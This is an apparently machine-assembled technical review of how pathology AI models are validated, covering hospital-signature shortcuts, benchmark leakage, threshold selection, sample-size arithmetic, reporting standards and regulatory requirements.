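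When a pathologist reviewed the detector's errors, the Virchow team (Vorontsov and colleagues) used a different threshold for each tissue. They chose each one using separate slides, on which it gave about 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity. A laboratory cannot choose a threshold this way for a tumour type until it has collected and labelled some cases.

CRISP's accuracy figures also depend on thresholds that changed between analyses. In uterine specimens, the separate results from the three external groups add up to 203 correct answers out of 219 (92.7%). When Zhao and colleagues analysed the same cases together, 190 were correct (86.8%). A fixed threshold would have given the same total both times, so the published accuracies do not show how the detector would perform with a threshold chosen in advance.

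The specificities in the CRISP table have the same limitation, because finding the threshold that gives 95% sensitivity requires knowing which cases are cancer. They also show how much the false-positive rate varies at that sensitivity. Skin had an AUC of 0.925 at Nanfang Hospital, but a threshold low enough to reach 95% sensitivity would have flagged 24 of the 41 cases without cancer. With only 15 skin cancers, reaching 95% means finding all of them, so the lowest-scoring cancer determines the threshold.

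CRISP's later study of 2,071 consecutive patients used cut-offs set in advance to pick out clear-cut cases. The patients were having thyroid, breast or lung surgery, and the training data included labels for all three organs, so the study did not test the cut-offs on a new organ.

Checking a threshold on a new tumour type takes more cases than most of these organs had. A detector that finds only 90% of cancers of a given type will find every cancer in a sample of 15 about 21% of the time. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95%, a team would need to test a threshold chosen beforehand on 59 cancers and miss none. Among the organs without labels in the CRISP table, only lymph node and colon/rectum had that many cancers across the five external hospitals.

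## Can a one-tumour dataset mislead even about its own tumour type?

A good score on one tumour type may not hold for the same tumour at another hospital, because a model can learn to recognise where a slide came from instead of what it shows. A dataset's labels can also hide part of the disease, its patients may come from only a few countries, and its test slides may already have been in the model's training data. The harm varies widely, and some models work almost as well in a distant country as in the one their training data came from.

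### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Each laboratory's staining, cutting and scanning leave traces on its slides, and together these form a hospital signature. The signature becomes a problem when hospitals contribute different shares of positive cases. Suppose a dataset has 100 slides from hospital A, 90 of them with cancer, and 100 from hospital B, 10 of them with cancer. A model that ignores the tissue and calls every slide from A cancer would get these results:

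| | Cancers found | Benign slides called benign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Hospital A alone | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Hospital B alone | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% |

A random split into training and test slides would not expose the shortcut, because both sets would have the same imbalance. Accuracy measured separately for each hospital would also look fine. But the AUC would fall from 0.90 for the whole dataset to 0.50 within either hospital, because the model gives every slide from one hospital the same score.

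Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) created an extreme version of this problem with real tissue in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*. They used patches from the two Dutch hospitals in CAMELYON16 to train simple classifiers on the output of several foundation models. In the most biased training set, all 3,200 normal patches came from Radboud University Medical Center and all 3,200 tumour patches came from UMC Utrecht. The test set reversed this pairing.

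The AUCs fell to near zero, meaning the classifiers ranked almost every normal patch above almost every tumour patch. The same foundation models did well when each hospital supplied equal numbers of both classes, so they could distinguish tumour from normal tissue, but the hospital was an easier clue. Standardising the stain colours helped but did not fully solve the problem. Few real datasets are this lopsided, and a reversed test penalises the shortcut as heavily as possible.

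### TCGA and the split by hospital

Concern about hospital signatures in TCGA largely began with *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021). The team studied six cancers in more than 3,000 patients and trained a neural network to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 for lung squamous cell carcinoma to 0.998 for the most common kidney cancer. A network that used only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the first network's accuracy. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 with every colour standardisation method the team tried.

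The hospitals' patients also differed. Cancer stage, for example, varied between hospitals in all six cancers. A model could therefore predict stage partly by recognising the hospital.

To measure how much models benefit from this, Howard and colleagues trained them to predict 58 features, including mutations, survival and tumour grade, and tested each model in two ways. In the ordinary split, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets. In the other, called preserved-site cross-validation, they divided the hospitals into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, then rotated the groups. They used an optimisation method to make the proportion of patients with the feature as nearly equal as possible across the groups.

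The split by hospital lowered AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that models could predict under the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable. These are some of the features that lost accuracy:

| Cancer | Feature | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, split by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Genetic ancestry | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Head and neck | RHOA mutation | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | ALK gene fusion | 0.637 | 0.417 |
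| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | Survival for three years without progression | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Colorectal | Mucinous type (a tumour rich in mucus) | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Performance changed little for features with a clear visible basis. Models could still distinguish lobular from ductal breast cancer and predict the grade of kidney tumours. They could also predict some mutations, such as TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer. The signature seems to matter most when the tissue contains few other clues.

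A drop in AUC can have causes other than the signature. Some of the mutations were rare, so their scores could have changed by chance. The colorectal cohort had few hospitals, and for one genetic marker a single group contained more than three-quarters of the patients. Splitting by hospital also cannot correct for anything all the hospitals share, such as TCGA's bias toward large surgical specimens.

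In *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (2019), Campanella, Hanna and colleagues trained a model on the public CAMELYON16 dataset to find breast cancer in lymph nodes. Its AUC was about 0.93 on the CAMELYON16 test slides but about 0.73 on slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering for the same task. The model predates pathology foundation models and learned from fewer than 400 slides, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems.

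### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

Foundation models can still pick up the signature, even though they learn from many more hospitals, because their training rewards them for capturing any difference between images, including differences in staining. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 kinds of tissue from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all 20. Simple classifiers could identify a patch's hospital from the models' output with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied normal tissue for training.

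PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, is based on the patches that a model treats as most similar. A value near 1 means similar patches mostly share a tissue class, and a value near 0 means they mostly share a hospital. Values differ widely between models. On the CAMELYON patches, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, measured 0.019 for Phikon-v2, 0.544 for UNI2-h and 0.799 for Virchow2.

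These figures describe patches, whereas a diagnosis depends on the whole slide. *HERO* (2026) identifies slide-level tests across institutions as a gap in the evidence. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran such a test on six foundation models and four tasks, each with slides from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed and raised the correlation between diagnosis and hospital in those slides through five levels, from none to complete. Diagnosis and hospital were always uncorrelated in the test slides.

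The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the whole range of correlations, and guessing would score 50%. These results used attention pooling to combine the patches.

| Foundation model | Skin: benign or malignant | CAMELYON16: tumour or none | TCGA: two breast cancers | TCGA: two lung cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| KEEP | 82.0% | 54.8% | 85.7% | 83.4% |
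| Virchow2 | 88.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| UNI2 | 87.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9% | 56.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| Kaiko | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.0% |

Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose, so the hospital signature affects slide-level results. The averages also depend on how hard each task was to begin with, so the columns are difficult to compare. All six models still averaged above 80% on the skin tumours.

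CONCH and KEEP, the only two models trained on images paired with text, did much better than the others on the TCGA tasks. Zhang, Kang and colleagues, who audited benchmark leakage, could still identify a slide's hospital from CONCH's output with an AUC of 0.955. A foundation model can therefore encode the hospital without the final classifier relying heavily on it.

Attempts to remove the signature have had mixed results. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts for average differences between hospitals, but it lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset. Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, retrained ten foundation models to be less sensitive to staining and scanners. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the average score on a set of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. None of the five CAMELYON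 hospitals had supplied slides for the retraining. Filiot and colleagues did not test whether classifiers built on the retrained models resist a biased training set like those of Carretero and colleagues.

Other studies suggest that the harm can be small. Mengliang Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, trained a small add-on that reduced the information about the hospital in foundation models' output for TCGA patches. Accuracy in classifying disease stayed largely the same, so the classifiers had probably not depended much on the hospital. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that several foundation models performed well on soft tissue tumours despite controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

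### Why pooling datasets does not solve the problem

Combining several single-tumour datasets makes a broader one, but each tumour type may then come from a different source. Suppose a team took breast lesions from BRACS, prostate biopsies from PANDA and colorectal cancers from SurGen, then trained a model to name the organ or tumour type. The breast slides come from one Italian institute, the prostate slides from Dutch and Swedish centres, and the colorectal slides from the UK, so a model that recognised only the source could name every tumour correctly. Breast, prostate and colon do look different, so the model might learn the tissue instead, but its score on the pooled data would not show which it had learned.

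Splitting the data by hospital cannot help here, because holding out the Italian institute would remove every breast slide from training. Statistical correction fails too, because removing the average difference between the sources would also remove the average difference between the tumours.

The same problem arises when a team takes cancers from TCGA and normal tissue from GTEx. It can even occur within one disease. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, cite earlier work on public pancreatic cancer collections, where a model's features separated images by dataset instead of by diagnosis.

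Separating the effect of tumour type from the effect of hospital requires at least two hospitals that each supply both tumour types. PathoROB includes 94 such combinations from TCGA, each with two tissue classes from the same two hospitals. These combinations are possible because many hospitals contributed to TCGA and some sent samples of several cancers.

Pooled datasets can still be used to test a finished cancer detector on each dataset separately, as long as each one has cancers and benign cases from the same laboratories. Each score then applies to its own dataset, but a difference between two scores would combine the effects of tumour type and laboratory, as in the mitosis experiments.

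### Atypical breast lesions

Hernandez and colleagues used four foundation models to train models on one breast dataset, BRACS. They then tested the trained models on 118 slides from a hospital in Granada, Spain, and 517 breast cases from HISTAI, and examined which diagnoses the models got wrong.

The difficult cases fall between harmless and cancerous growth in the milk ducts:

- Usual hyperplasia is a benign overgrowth that doctors follow up.
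- Flat atypia is a thin layer of slightly abnormal cells, and often leads to surgery or preventive treatment.
- Atypical hyperplasia has more abnormal growth, and leads to surgery or preventive treatment.
- Carcinoma in situ is cancer that has not spread beyond the ducts.

Pathologists find these hard too. In an earlier study that the paper cites, they agreed with the reference diagnosis in about half of atypia cases, compared with more than 90% of invasive cancers.

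Within BRACS, the models separated malignant slides from all others with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.95. But they correctly classified only 22% of the slides labelled atypical hyperplasia and called another 35% benign. The average AUC over benign, atypical and malignant slides was 0.86 to 0.88, which partly hid this weakness.

Slide labels are one reason such a dataset can mislead. BRACS labels each slide by its most severe lesion, so a slide with both atypical hyperplasia and carcinoma in situ is labelled only as carcinoma. Only 39% of the slides on which experts had outlined atypical hyperplasia had that label. The models were therefore trained on most of this tissue under a different label.

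The models also had trouble classifying lesions that they did not have to find. Hernandez and colleagues got about a quarter of the possible improvement by giving the models only the patches inside the experts' outlines. They got most of the rest by training a separate classifier for each pair of neighbouring diagnoses, using labels for individual lesions.

The reasons depend on how each lesion is defined. Atypical hyperplasia and low-grade carcinoma in situ contain the same kind of cells and differ in extent, with a boundary at about two millimetres or two ducts, but a weighted average of patches does not measure size. Flat atypia is often a tiny part of a large slide, so the surrounding benign tissue dilutes it in the average.

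The models were then tested on the two new sources without any adjustment. The ranges in the table cover the four foundation models, but only Virchow2 was tested on HISTAI.

| Measure | BRACS | Granada | HISTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, atypical hyperplasia or carcinoma in situ | 0.67–0.70 | 0.92–0.96 | – |
| AUC, benign or atypical | 0.75–0.79 | 0.45–0.60 | – |
| AUC, usual or atypical hyperplasia | – | 0.21–0.41 | 0.47 |
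| Specificity at the BRACS threshold | 0.48–0.53 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.22 |

The result in the first row improved, probably because a pathologist had chosen Granada slides that each showed only one kind of lesion. These slides may also be clearer than routine ones. Usual and atypical hyperplasia came out in the wrong order in Granada, but there were only 8 slides of one and 11 of the other.

The last row matters most for practical use. The team had chosen the threshold in BRACS to catch at least 94% of slides with atypia or cancer, so that a laboratory could set the rest aside as probably benign. The models still caught the lesions at both new sources. But in Granada they also flagged almost every benign slide, so they would be useless for reducing pathologists' work.

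A difference in case mix does not explain the failure. After reweighting BRACS to match Granada's mix, Hernandez and colleagues expected an AUC of 0.77 to 0.83 for separating benign from atypical slides, far above the 0.45 to 0.60 they observed. They then trained a classifier to tell Granada patches from BRACS patches, and it had an AUC of 1.00, even on fat, which contains no diagnostic information. The benign slides' scores had shifted in almost exactly the direction that separated the two sources.

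Adjusting the features to correct the signature restored little of the lost specificity. Specificity rose by 0.02 to 0.05 for three of the foundation models. It rose more for the fourth, but that model missed more lesions. Resetting the threshold with 100 local slides did not restore performance either, because the benign slides had moved closer to the lesions and changing the threshold cannot reverse that.

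HISTAI's results are less certain because the team took its labels from case reports, and a lesion described in a report may not appear on the scanned slides. Even so, specificity fell at both sources, which came from different countries and had different kinds of labels.

### Whose tissue is in the dataset?

A dataset may also represent only some of the people who get a disease. In *The PAR dataset*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) report that public prostate collections come mostly from Europe and North America, with one from Singapore. Their dataset adds 339 slides from 185 patients at PAR Hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. They describe it as the first open digital pathology dataset from the Middle East.

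The team found 239 prostate needle biopsies in an archive of 30,056 cases. The laboratory had lost the tissue blocks for 54 of them. Many of the old slides had faded, so staff cut and stained new sections from the remaining blocks. Researchers in Stockholm then scanned each slide on three scanners, including a low-cost compact model.

Two Iraqi pathologists graded nearly all the slides, and a Norwegian specialist graded 59. The dataset keeps their grades separate, which shows how much a score can depend on who supplies the ground truth. One Iraqi pathologist called 164 slides benign and gave 41 the highest grade, while the other called 208 benign and gave 86 the highest.

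The slides provide good evidence that AI can transfer to a new population. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, tested three models trained on 51,247 biopsy slides from Sweden and Norway. These are the results for detecting cancer, with the first Iraqi pathologist's diagnosis as the reference:

| Model | AUC | Specificity |
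|---|---|---|
| Built for prostate biopsies | 0.966 | 94.5% |
| Based on Virchow2 | – | 88.4% |
| Based on UNI | 0.916 | 85.4% |

All three found at least 97% of the cancers. In grading, the models agreed with the pathologists as well as the pathologists agreed with each other (average weighted kappa 0.801 versus 0.799). Results were also consistent across the three scanners.

The test covered new patients and a new laboratory's staining, but it used fresh sections scanned in Stockholm, which are easier to work with than faded slides scanned locally. One hospital also cannot represent the whole region. Healthcare in Europe reports that a team at Harvard Medical School found that several major pathology models performed unequally across gender, race and age groups, and reduced the differences with a new training framework.

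### The same slides, used again and again

TCGA and CAMELYON are so widely used that the same slide can help pretrain an encoder, train an aggregator and test the result. Research on hospital signatures also depends on these datasets, whose slides appear in PathoROB and in the experiments of Carretero and colleagues and of Zhang, Wu and colleagues. The evidence that signatures matter therefore comes mostly from a few cancers and hospitals.

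Reuse is especially common in multimodal benchmarks, which test whether a model can answer written questions about a slide. In their July 2026 audit, Zhang, Kang and colleagues compared patient and hospital codes in eight training collections and four test sets, all four derived from TCGA. One collection, WSI-Bench, included every patient in the WSI-VQA test set and 92.3% of those in the SlideBench test set. Researchers still often present results on such test sets as if the slides were new to the model.

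Removing duplicate patients does not remove the hospital signature. WSI-VQA's training and test sets share no patients, but every hospital in the test set also appears in the training set. One collection shared no patients with any of the four test sets, but shared about 10% to 11% of hospitals with three of them.

It is less clear how much this overlap raises scores. Zhang, Kang and colleagues ran a published model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench and compared its scores for patients who were in its training data with those for patients who were not. On questions about microscopic appearance, it scored 71.8% for patients in the training data and 64.3% for the others. On questions about diagnosis, it scored 64.8% and 61.4%. It also scored higher for patients in the training data when the comparison covered only uterine cancer, or uterine and colon cancer together. But the figures for the other patients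 rest on only 14 questions about appearance and 44 about diagnosis, so either gap could be due to chance.

Comparing scores across models does not settle whether training on test patients inflates them. The highest SlideBench score in the audit, 89.6%, came from a model trained on 92.3% of the test patients. But a model with no patient overlap scored 81.2%, and one with 94.3% overlap scored 46.5%. The true overlap may be higher, because the encoders' private training slides have not been traced.

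The models in that comparison were built for pathology. General-purpose AI models learn from a much wider range of material, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested whether one could help to avoid hospital signatures. Their system, GLMP, works as follows:

1. Virchow2 groups similar patches within one slide.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, describes the tissue in each group. Its instructions tell it to ignore colour and brightness.
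3. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers.
4. Each patch receives a weighted average of these lists, depending on how closely it resembles each group.

A phrase such as "crowded cells with large nuclei" doesn't describe how pink the stain was, so much of the signature should disappear at the second step. GLMP did not get worse in the reversed CAMELYON16 test. On lung cancer slides from TCGA, it got worse as the bias increased, but it was the only system with an AUC above 0.5 at the most extreme setting. Some pathology models were more accurate when the training and test patches came from the same hospitals. Two open-weight general-purpose models did worse than Gemini in the same role.

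This is promising evidence from a narrow set of tumours. The five datasets contain 189 slides, covering breast cancer, its spread to lymph nodes, one type of lung cancer and two groups of skin tumours. The team chose two skin datasets published after Gemini's training data ended, but ran the reversed tests on CAMELYON16 and TCGA, which have been public for years. Several public collections pair TCGA slides with text, so Gemini may have seen descriptions of some of the test cases.

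## What test data would support a broader claim, and how do published studies compare?

To support the claim that software works on whatever a laboratory receives, a team has to test it on a fair sample of what laboratories receive, with enough cases of each important diagnosis to measure the errors for each one separately. Published tests fall well short of this. In *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025) found 239 papers on lung cancer models, only about a tenth of which tested a model on outside data.

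### From intended use to test set

Homeyer and colleagues' 2022 recommendations came from a committee of commercial developers, pathologists and researchers. They begin with the software's intended use, meaning the diagnostic task and any limits on the images, such as one scanner or one kind of specimen. The test set must be an adequate sample of the "target population", which is every image the software could encounter in that use. The team should define this population before collecting any slides, so that it cannot later change the definition to leave out cases the software got wrong.

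The slides should come from the point in the workflow where the laboratory would use the software. The test can leave out blurred scans if staff reject them before the software runs, but should otherwise include them. Many images fall between usable and unusable, so Homeyer and colleagues suggest preparing examples of both for the people who sort them. The team should also publish its reasons for rejecting images, so that readers can judge exclusions like those in the Japanese melanoma study, which dropped a fifth of its melanomas.

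Homeyer and colleagues prefer new cases, collected under a written protocol, to existing collections. Existing collections were usually assembled for another purpose, and it is hard to correct for how their cases were chosen. TCGA, for example, favoured large pieces of tumour, which suited genetic tests.

Results for subgroups also need careful interpretation. If a hospital scanned most of its older patients' slides on one machine, a difference in accuracy between age groups could be partly due to the scanner. It can also be hard to predict which subgroups a model will do poorly on. Software can help find some of them by grouping test images that look alike. If the model does much worse on one group, pathologists can examine those slides to find out why.

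The test slides should come from different hospitals than the training slides, and developers should use them only once, on a finished model. Homeyer and colleagues advise against running final tests on datasets published for contests or studies, since developers may already have used them, perhaps unknowingly through a pretrained encoder. Following this advice strictly would rule out nearly every open collection as final evidence for a product, but researchers could still use the collections to develop and compare methods.

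The main difficulty is that nobody can list everything in a target population. A team can compare its test set with a laboratory's records by age, scanner or diagnosis, but cannot prove that the sample is representative in every way that matters. Homeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on how many laboratories and scanners a test needs.

### Newer standards for reporting and bias

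Two standards published since then make a narrow test easier to recognise. STARD is a checklist of what researchers should report about the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended it to AI with 18 new or modified items, after consulting more than 240 people. These items, from a copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, matter most for the breadth of a claim:

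| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 10 | Whether the patients were consecutive, random or a convenience series |
| 11 | Whether the data came from routine care, a special collection or an open repository |
| 15c | The threshold, and whether the team set it in advance |
| 22 | The intended sample size and how the team chose it |
| 26b | The other diagnoses among patients without the target condition |
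| 28 | Whether the data match the distribution of the condition expected in the intended use |
| 29 | How an outside test set differs from the training data |

Item 26b would reveal a cancer dataset whose only comparison slides are normal tissue, one cause of the spectrum effect.

The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still have a narrow test set. Researchers can also leave items blank. The copy quoted here is from a study of acoustic features whose researchers gave no page number for the sample size or the analysis of errors and bias.

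Reviewers use a different tool, QUADAS, to judge published studies. Its third version appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first write down their question and design an ideal trial to answer it, then compare each published result with that trial. They assess the risk of bias in four areas: the participants, the test being evaluated, the target condition and the analysis. For the first three, they also judge applicability, which is how well the result fits the question.

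A study of a single tumour type can have a low risk of bias and still apply poorly to a broader question. Suppose a team tests a cancer detector on every prostate biopsy from three hospitals over a year, with reliable labels and a threshold set in advance. The risk of bias is low, and the result applies well to whether the detector finds cancer in prostate biopsies, but hardly applies to whether it finds cancer in any biopsy.

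QUADAS-3 also lets reviewers judge each result in a study separately, whereas the previous version had them give one judgement for the whole study. A study of 500 breast cancers and 12 pancreatic cancers can therefore receive a good rating for the breast result and a poor one for the pancreatic result.

### Three ways to choose the cases

Suppose a laboratory handles 10,000 cases a year, including 100 of one rare cancer, and a team has time to test software on 1,000 cases.

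The team could test the software on 1,000 consecutive cases. This would show how often it is right in that laboratory, how many false alarms it raises and how well it works on poor slides. The Brazilian test of Paige Prostate used this design for prostate biopsies. But the 1,000 cases would include only about ten of the rare cancers.

Alternatively, the team could take all 100 rare cancers and a random 900 of the other 9,900 cases. Suppose the software is right on 80 of the rare cancers and 855 of the others. Its raw accuracy is 93.5%. Rare cancers make up 10% of this test but only 1% of the laboratory's cases, so the team reweights the results (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95) and gets 94.85%. The team has a realistic overall figure and a useful measurement of accuracy on the rare cancers, where the software's error rate is four times as high as on the other cases.

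This works only if the team knows the laboratory's true proportions and draws the 900 other cases at random. Even then, an archive search finds cancers by their recorded diagnosis, so it cannot find those that pathologists missed. The random 900 may include a few of these, but the team will notice them only if someone checks the original diagnoses.

In a stress test, pathologists pick difficult cases, such as faint tumours, benign lookalikes and folded tissue, to find out what makes the software fail. Testing mitosis detectors on "challenging" regions in the 2025 MIDOG contest revealed many false positives that testing on hotspots had missed. A stress-test score can't be converted into an overall accuracy, because nobody knows how often such difficult cases occur.

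| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive cases | How often is the software right in this laboratory? | Few rare tumours |
| Oversampling, then reweighting | How well does it do on each type, and overall? | Depends on correct proportions and recorded diagnoses |
| Stress test | What makes it fail? | Cannot show how often it will fail |

A broad claim probably needs all three, with the results reported separately.

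Large archives make it possible to oversample rare tumours. The Medical University of Graz handled 54,558 cases in 2023, so a tumour that accounts for one case in 10,000 would have appeared five or six times. According to Fiala and colleagues, the university's pathologists examined 1,040,984 cases between 1984 and 2019, which would include about 104 cases of that tumour at the same rate. But some of the slides would be 40 years old, and old stains fade, as the team in Erbil found. The definitions of some tumours have also changed.

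### How many cases are enough?

If software finds all 30 cancers of a rare type in a test, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but it could still miss almost one in ten in practice. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Software that misses 10% of these cancers would therefore still have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of finding all 30.

When an AI misses none of n cases, the usual upper limit on its miss rate m is the rate at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for all but the smallest samples.

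| Cancers tested, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To show that the miss rate is at most 5%, a team needs to test the software on 59 cancers if it misses none, 93 if it misses one, or 124 if it misses two. Showing this for each of 20 tumour types would take 1,180 cancers, even if the software missed none.

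Small samples can also make software seem more accurate on some tumour types than others when it is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose software misses 5% of cancers in each of 20 types, and a team tests 30 cancers of each type. By chance, the software would find every cancer in about four of the types and miss at least one in each of the others.

Researchers disagree about whether artificial images can help. Arun and colleagues suggest enlarging a test set by data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images, and consider this particularly valuable for rare cancers. Homeyer and colleagues say that artificial images cannot replace real ones in a test, because they rest on simplified models of how tissue varies. For estimating a miss rate, Homeyer and colleagues have the better argument. Eight rotated copies of each of 30 tumours make 240 images, but n in the formula is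 still 30, because the copies add no new patients. Altered copies are useful for narrower purposes, such as checking whether a change of colour alters the software's answer.

A team that cannot collect enough cases of each type can make a more modest claim. If it tests 59 cancers drawn at random from a mixture of 20 rare types and the software finds them all, it can claim a miss rate of at most 5% for that mixture. It cannot claim this for any single type, because the sample may include only two or three cases of that type.

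### What the lung cancer studies tested

Arun and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2010 and October 2024, and 22 met their criteria for external validation. Their review includes several studies described earlier, such as Virchow and the TCGA experiment that tested detectors across 19 cancers.

Sixteen of the 22 models classified lung cancer by subtype. Thirteen distinguished adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, and three could also recognise small cell carcinoma. Ten of the 16 also separated malignant from non-malignant tissue. But none of these tasks includes, for example, recognising a bowel cancer that has spread to the lung.

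Average AUCs for subtyping ranged from 0.746 to 0.999. The studies often left out what a laboratory would need to interpret such figures:

| Feature of the study | Lung studies that had it |
|---|---|
| Number of test samples reported | 19 of 22 |
| Sensitivity or specificity reported | 4 of 22 |
| Details of the intended clinical setting | 3 of 22 |
| Proportions of subtypes and stages reported | about 2 of 22 |
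| Results by ethnic group | none |
| Completed prospective cohort | none |

A prospective cohort study would enrol patients before anyone knew their diagnosis, then run the software on all of them. Ten of the 22 studies had a retrospective case-control design, in which researchers gather slides of known cancers and known comparison cases separately. This design tends to leave out patients whose disease is early or unclear. The only prospective study also used a case-control design, with 20 samples from one Dutch centre.

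The missing proportions matter most for broader claims because, without them, another hospital can't reweight a model's results to fit its own patients, even if it trusts the results for each subtype.

TCGA was an external test set in eight of the 22 studies, and five of those eight used only public data. It is an external test for a model trained on other slides, but it reveals little about small biopsies or benign lookalikes. Arun and colleagues recommend restricted hospital data for retrospective tests, partly because public repositories sometimes contain the same images. Fifteen of the 22 studies used at least some restricted data, but other teams cannot check those slides or repeat the tests.

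Arun and colleagues judged 19 of the 22 studies (86%) to be at high risk of bias in participant selection or study design. They used their own adaptation of the older QUADAS-2 and gave the poor ratings mainly because the patients lacked diversity. Under QUADAS-3, a reviewer might treat some of that lack of diversity as a problem of applicability instead. The 86% therefore reflects both how narrow the studies were and how likely their results were to be wrong for the patients they included.

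The review covers a single cancer, but the pattern is probably common, and the review of mitosis detectors described earlier reached a similar conclusion. Research has also progressed since October 2024. CRISP's test on consecutive surgical patients included lung operations, and Arun and colleagues found a lung cancer trial that was recruiting patients for a prospective cohort.

### Testing without publishing the slides

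A hospital that cannot publish its slides can still contribute to a broad test by lending them to an organiser who keeps them hidden, or by running the software on its own computers.

Homeyer and colleagues would ideally keep all test sets unpublished and have an independent body run the evaluation. The 2025 MIDOG contest came close to this for mitosis detection by keeping its test images hidden. Every team faced the same test and none could tune its detector to the test slides, so the sharp fall in precision outside hotspots is strong evidence about current methods.

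The contest covered 12 tumour types but had only about ten cases of each, too few to show how much the detectors' performance varies between patients with the same disease. A hidden test set also becomes less reliable if teams can submit repeatedly, because they can learn from each score what works on those particular slides. MIDOG limited this by allowing one final submission per team.

Running the software inside each hospital, often called federated evaluation, avoids moving the slides at all:

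1. The developer fixes the model and its threshold, then packages the software so that a hospital can run it.
2. Each hospital selects cases by the same written rules.
3. Staff run the software and compare its answers with the diagnoses.
4. The hospital returns only the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each tumour type.
5. A coordinator adds up the numbers from all the hospitals.

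The hospitals have to report their counts of correct and incorrect results at the same threshold, because each could have a high AUC even if no single threshold worked for all of them.

This approach can reach recent cases, benign tissue and rare tumours that hospitals are unwilling to release. It also tests the software on the hospitals' own scanners. But it works only where a laboratory scans its slides, and most US practices in the 2025 survey did not. Hospitals may label borderline cases differently, and the developer cannot look at the errors, so a local pathologist has to review them. For very rare tumours, a count of one or two could identify a patient, so a hospital may have to combine several tumour types before sharing the counts.

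### How regulators limit a claim

Regulators authorise software for a stated use, and the maker must provide evidence for that use. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) defines clinical validation as objective evidence that the software reliably achieves meaningful results in its target population when people use it as intended.

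Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, shows how specific the use can be. The software helps pathologists find suspicious areas on scanned needle biopsies of the prostate, and the pathologist still makes the diagnosis. This use excludes whole prostates removed by surgery and lymph nodes to which prostate cancer has spread, although the tumour type is the same. But it includes every benign condition that appears in a needle biopsy, so a dataset containing only prostate cancer would be too narrow to test the software.

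The FDA also expects the product's labelling to disclose weaknesses in the test data that could make the software fail, such as too few cases of an important subgroup. It does not set a minimum number of cases or hospitals. Homeyer and colleagues cite evidence that makers tested many FDA-approved AI devices at only a few sites, with limited geographic diversity.

In the European Union, pathology software falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which had no specific requirements for test datasets when Homeyer and colleagues reviewed it in 2022. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. Under the version in force since the 2026 amendments (European Commission, *Article 10*), test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the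 system, as far as that purpose requires.

The Act's wording is more realistic than that of the 2021 proposal, which simply required data to be representative, complete and free of errors. The Act also lets developers meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so a company could combine several single-tumour collections. It would still need benign cases and would have to deal with differences between the hospitals that supplied the collections.

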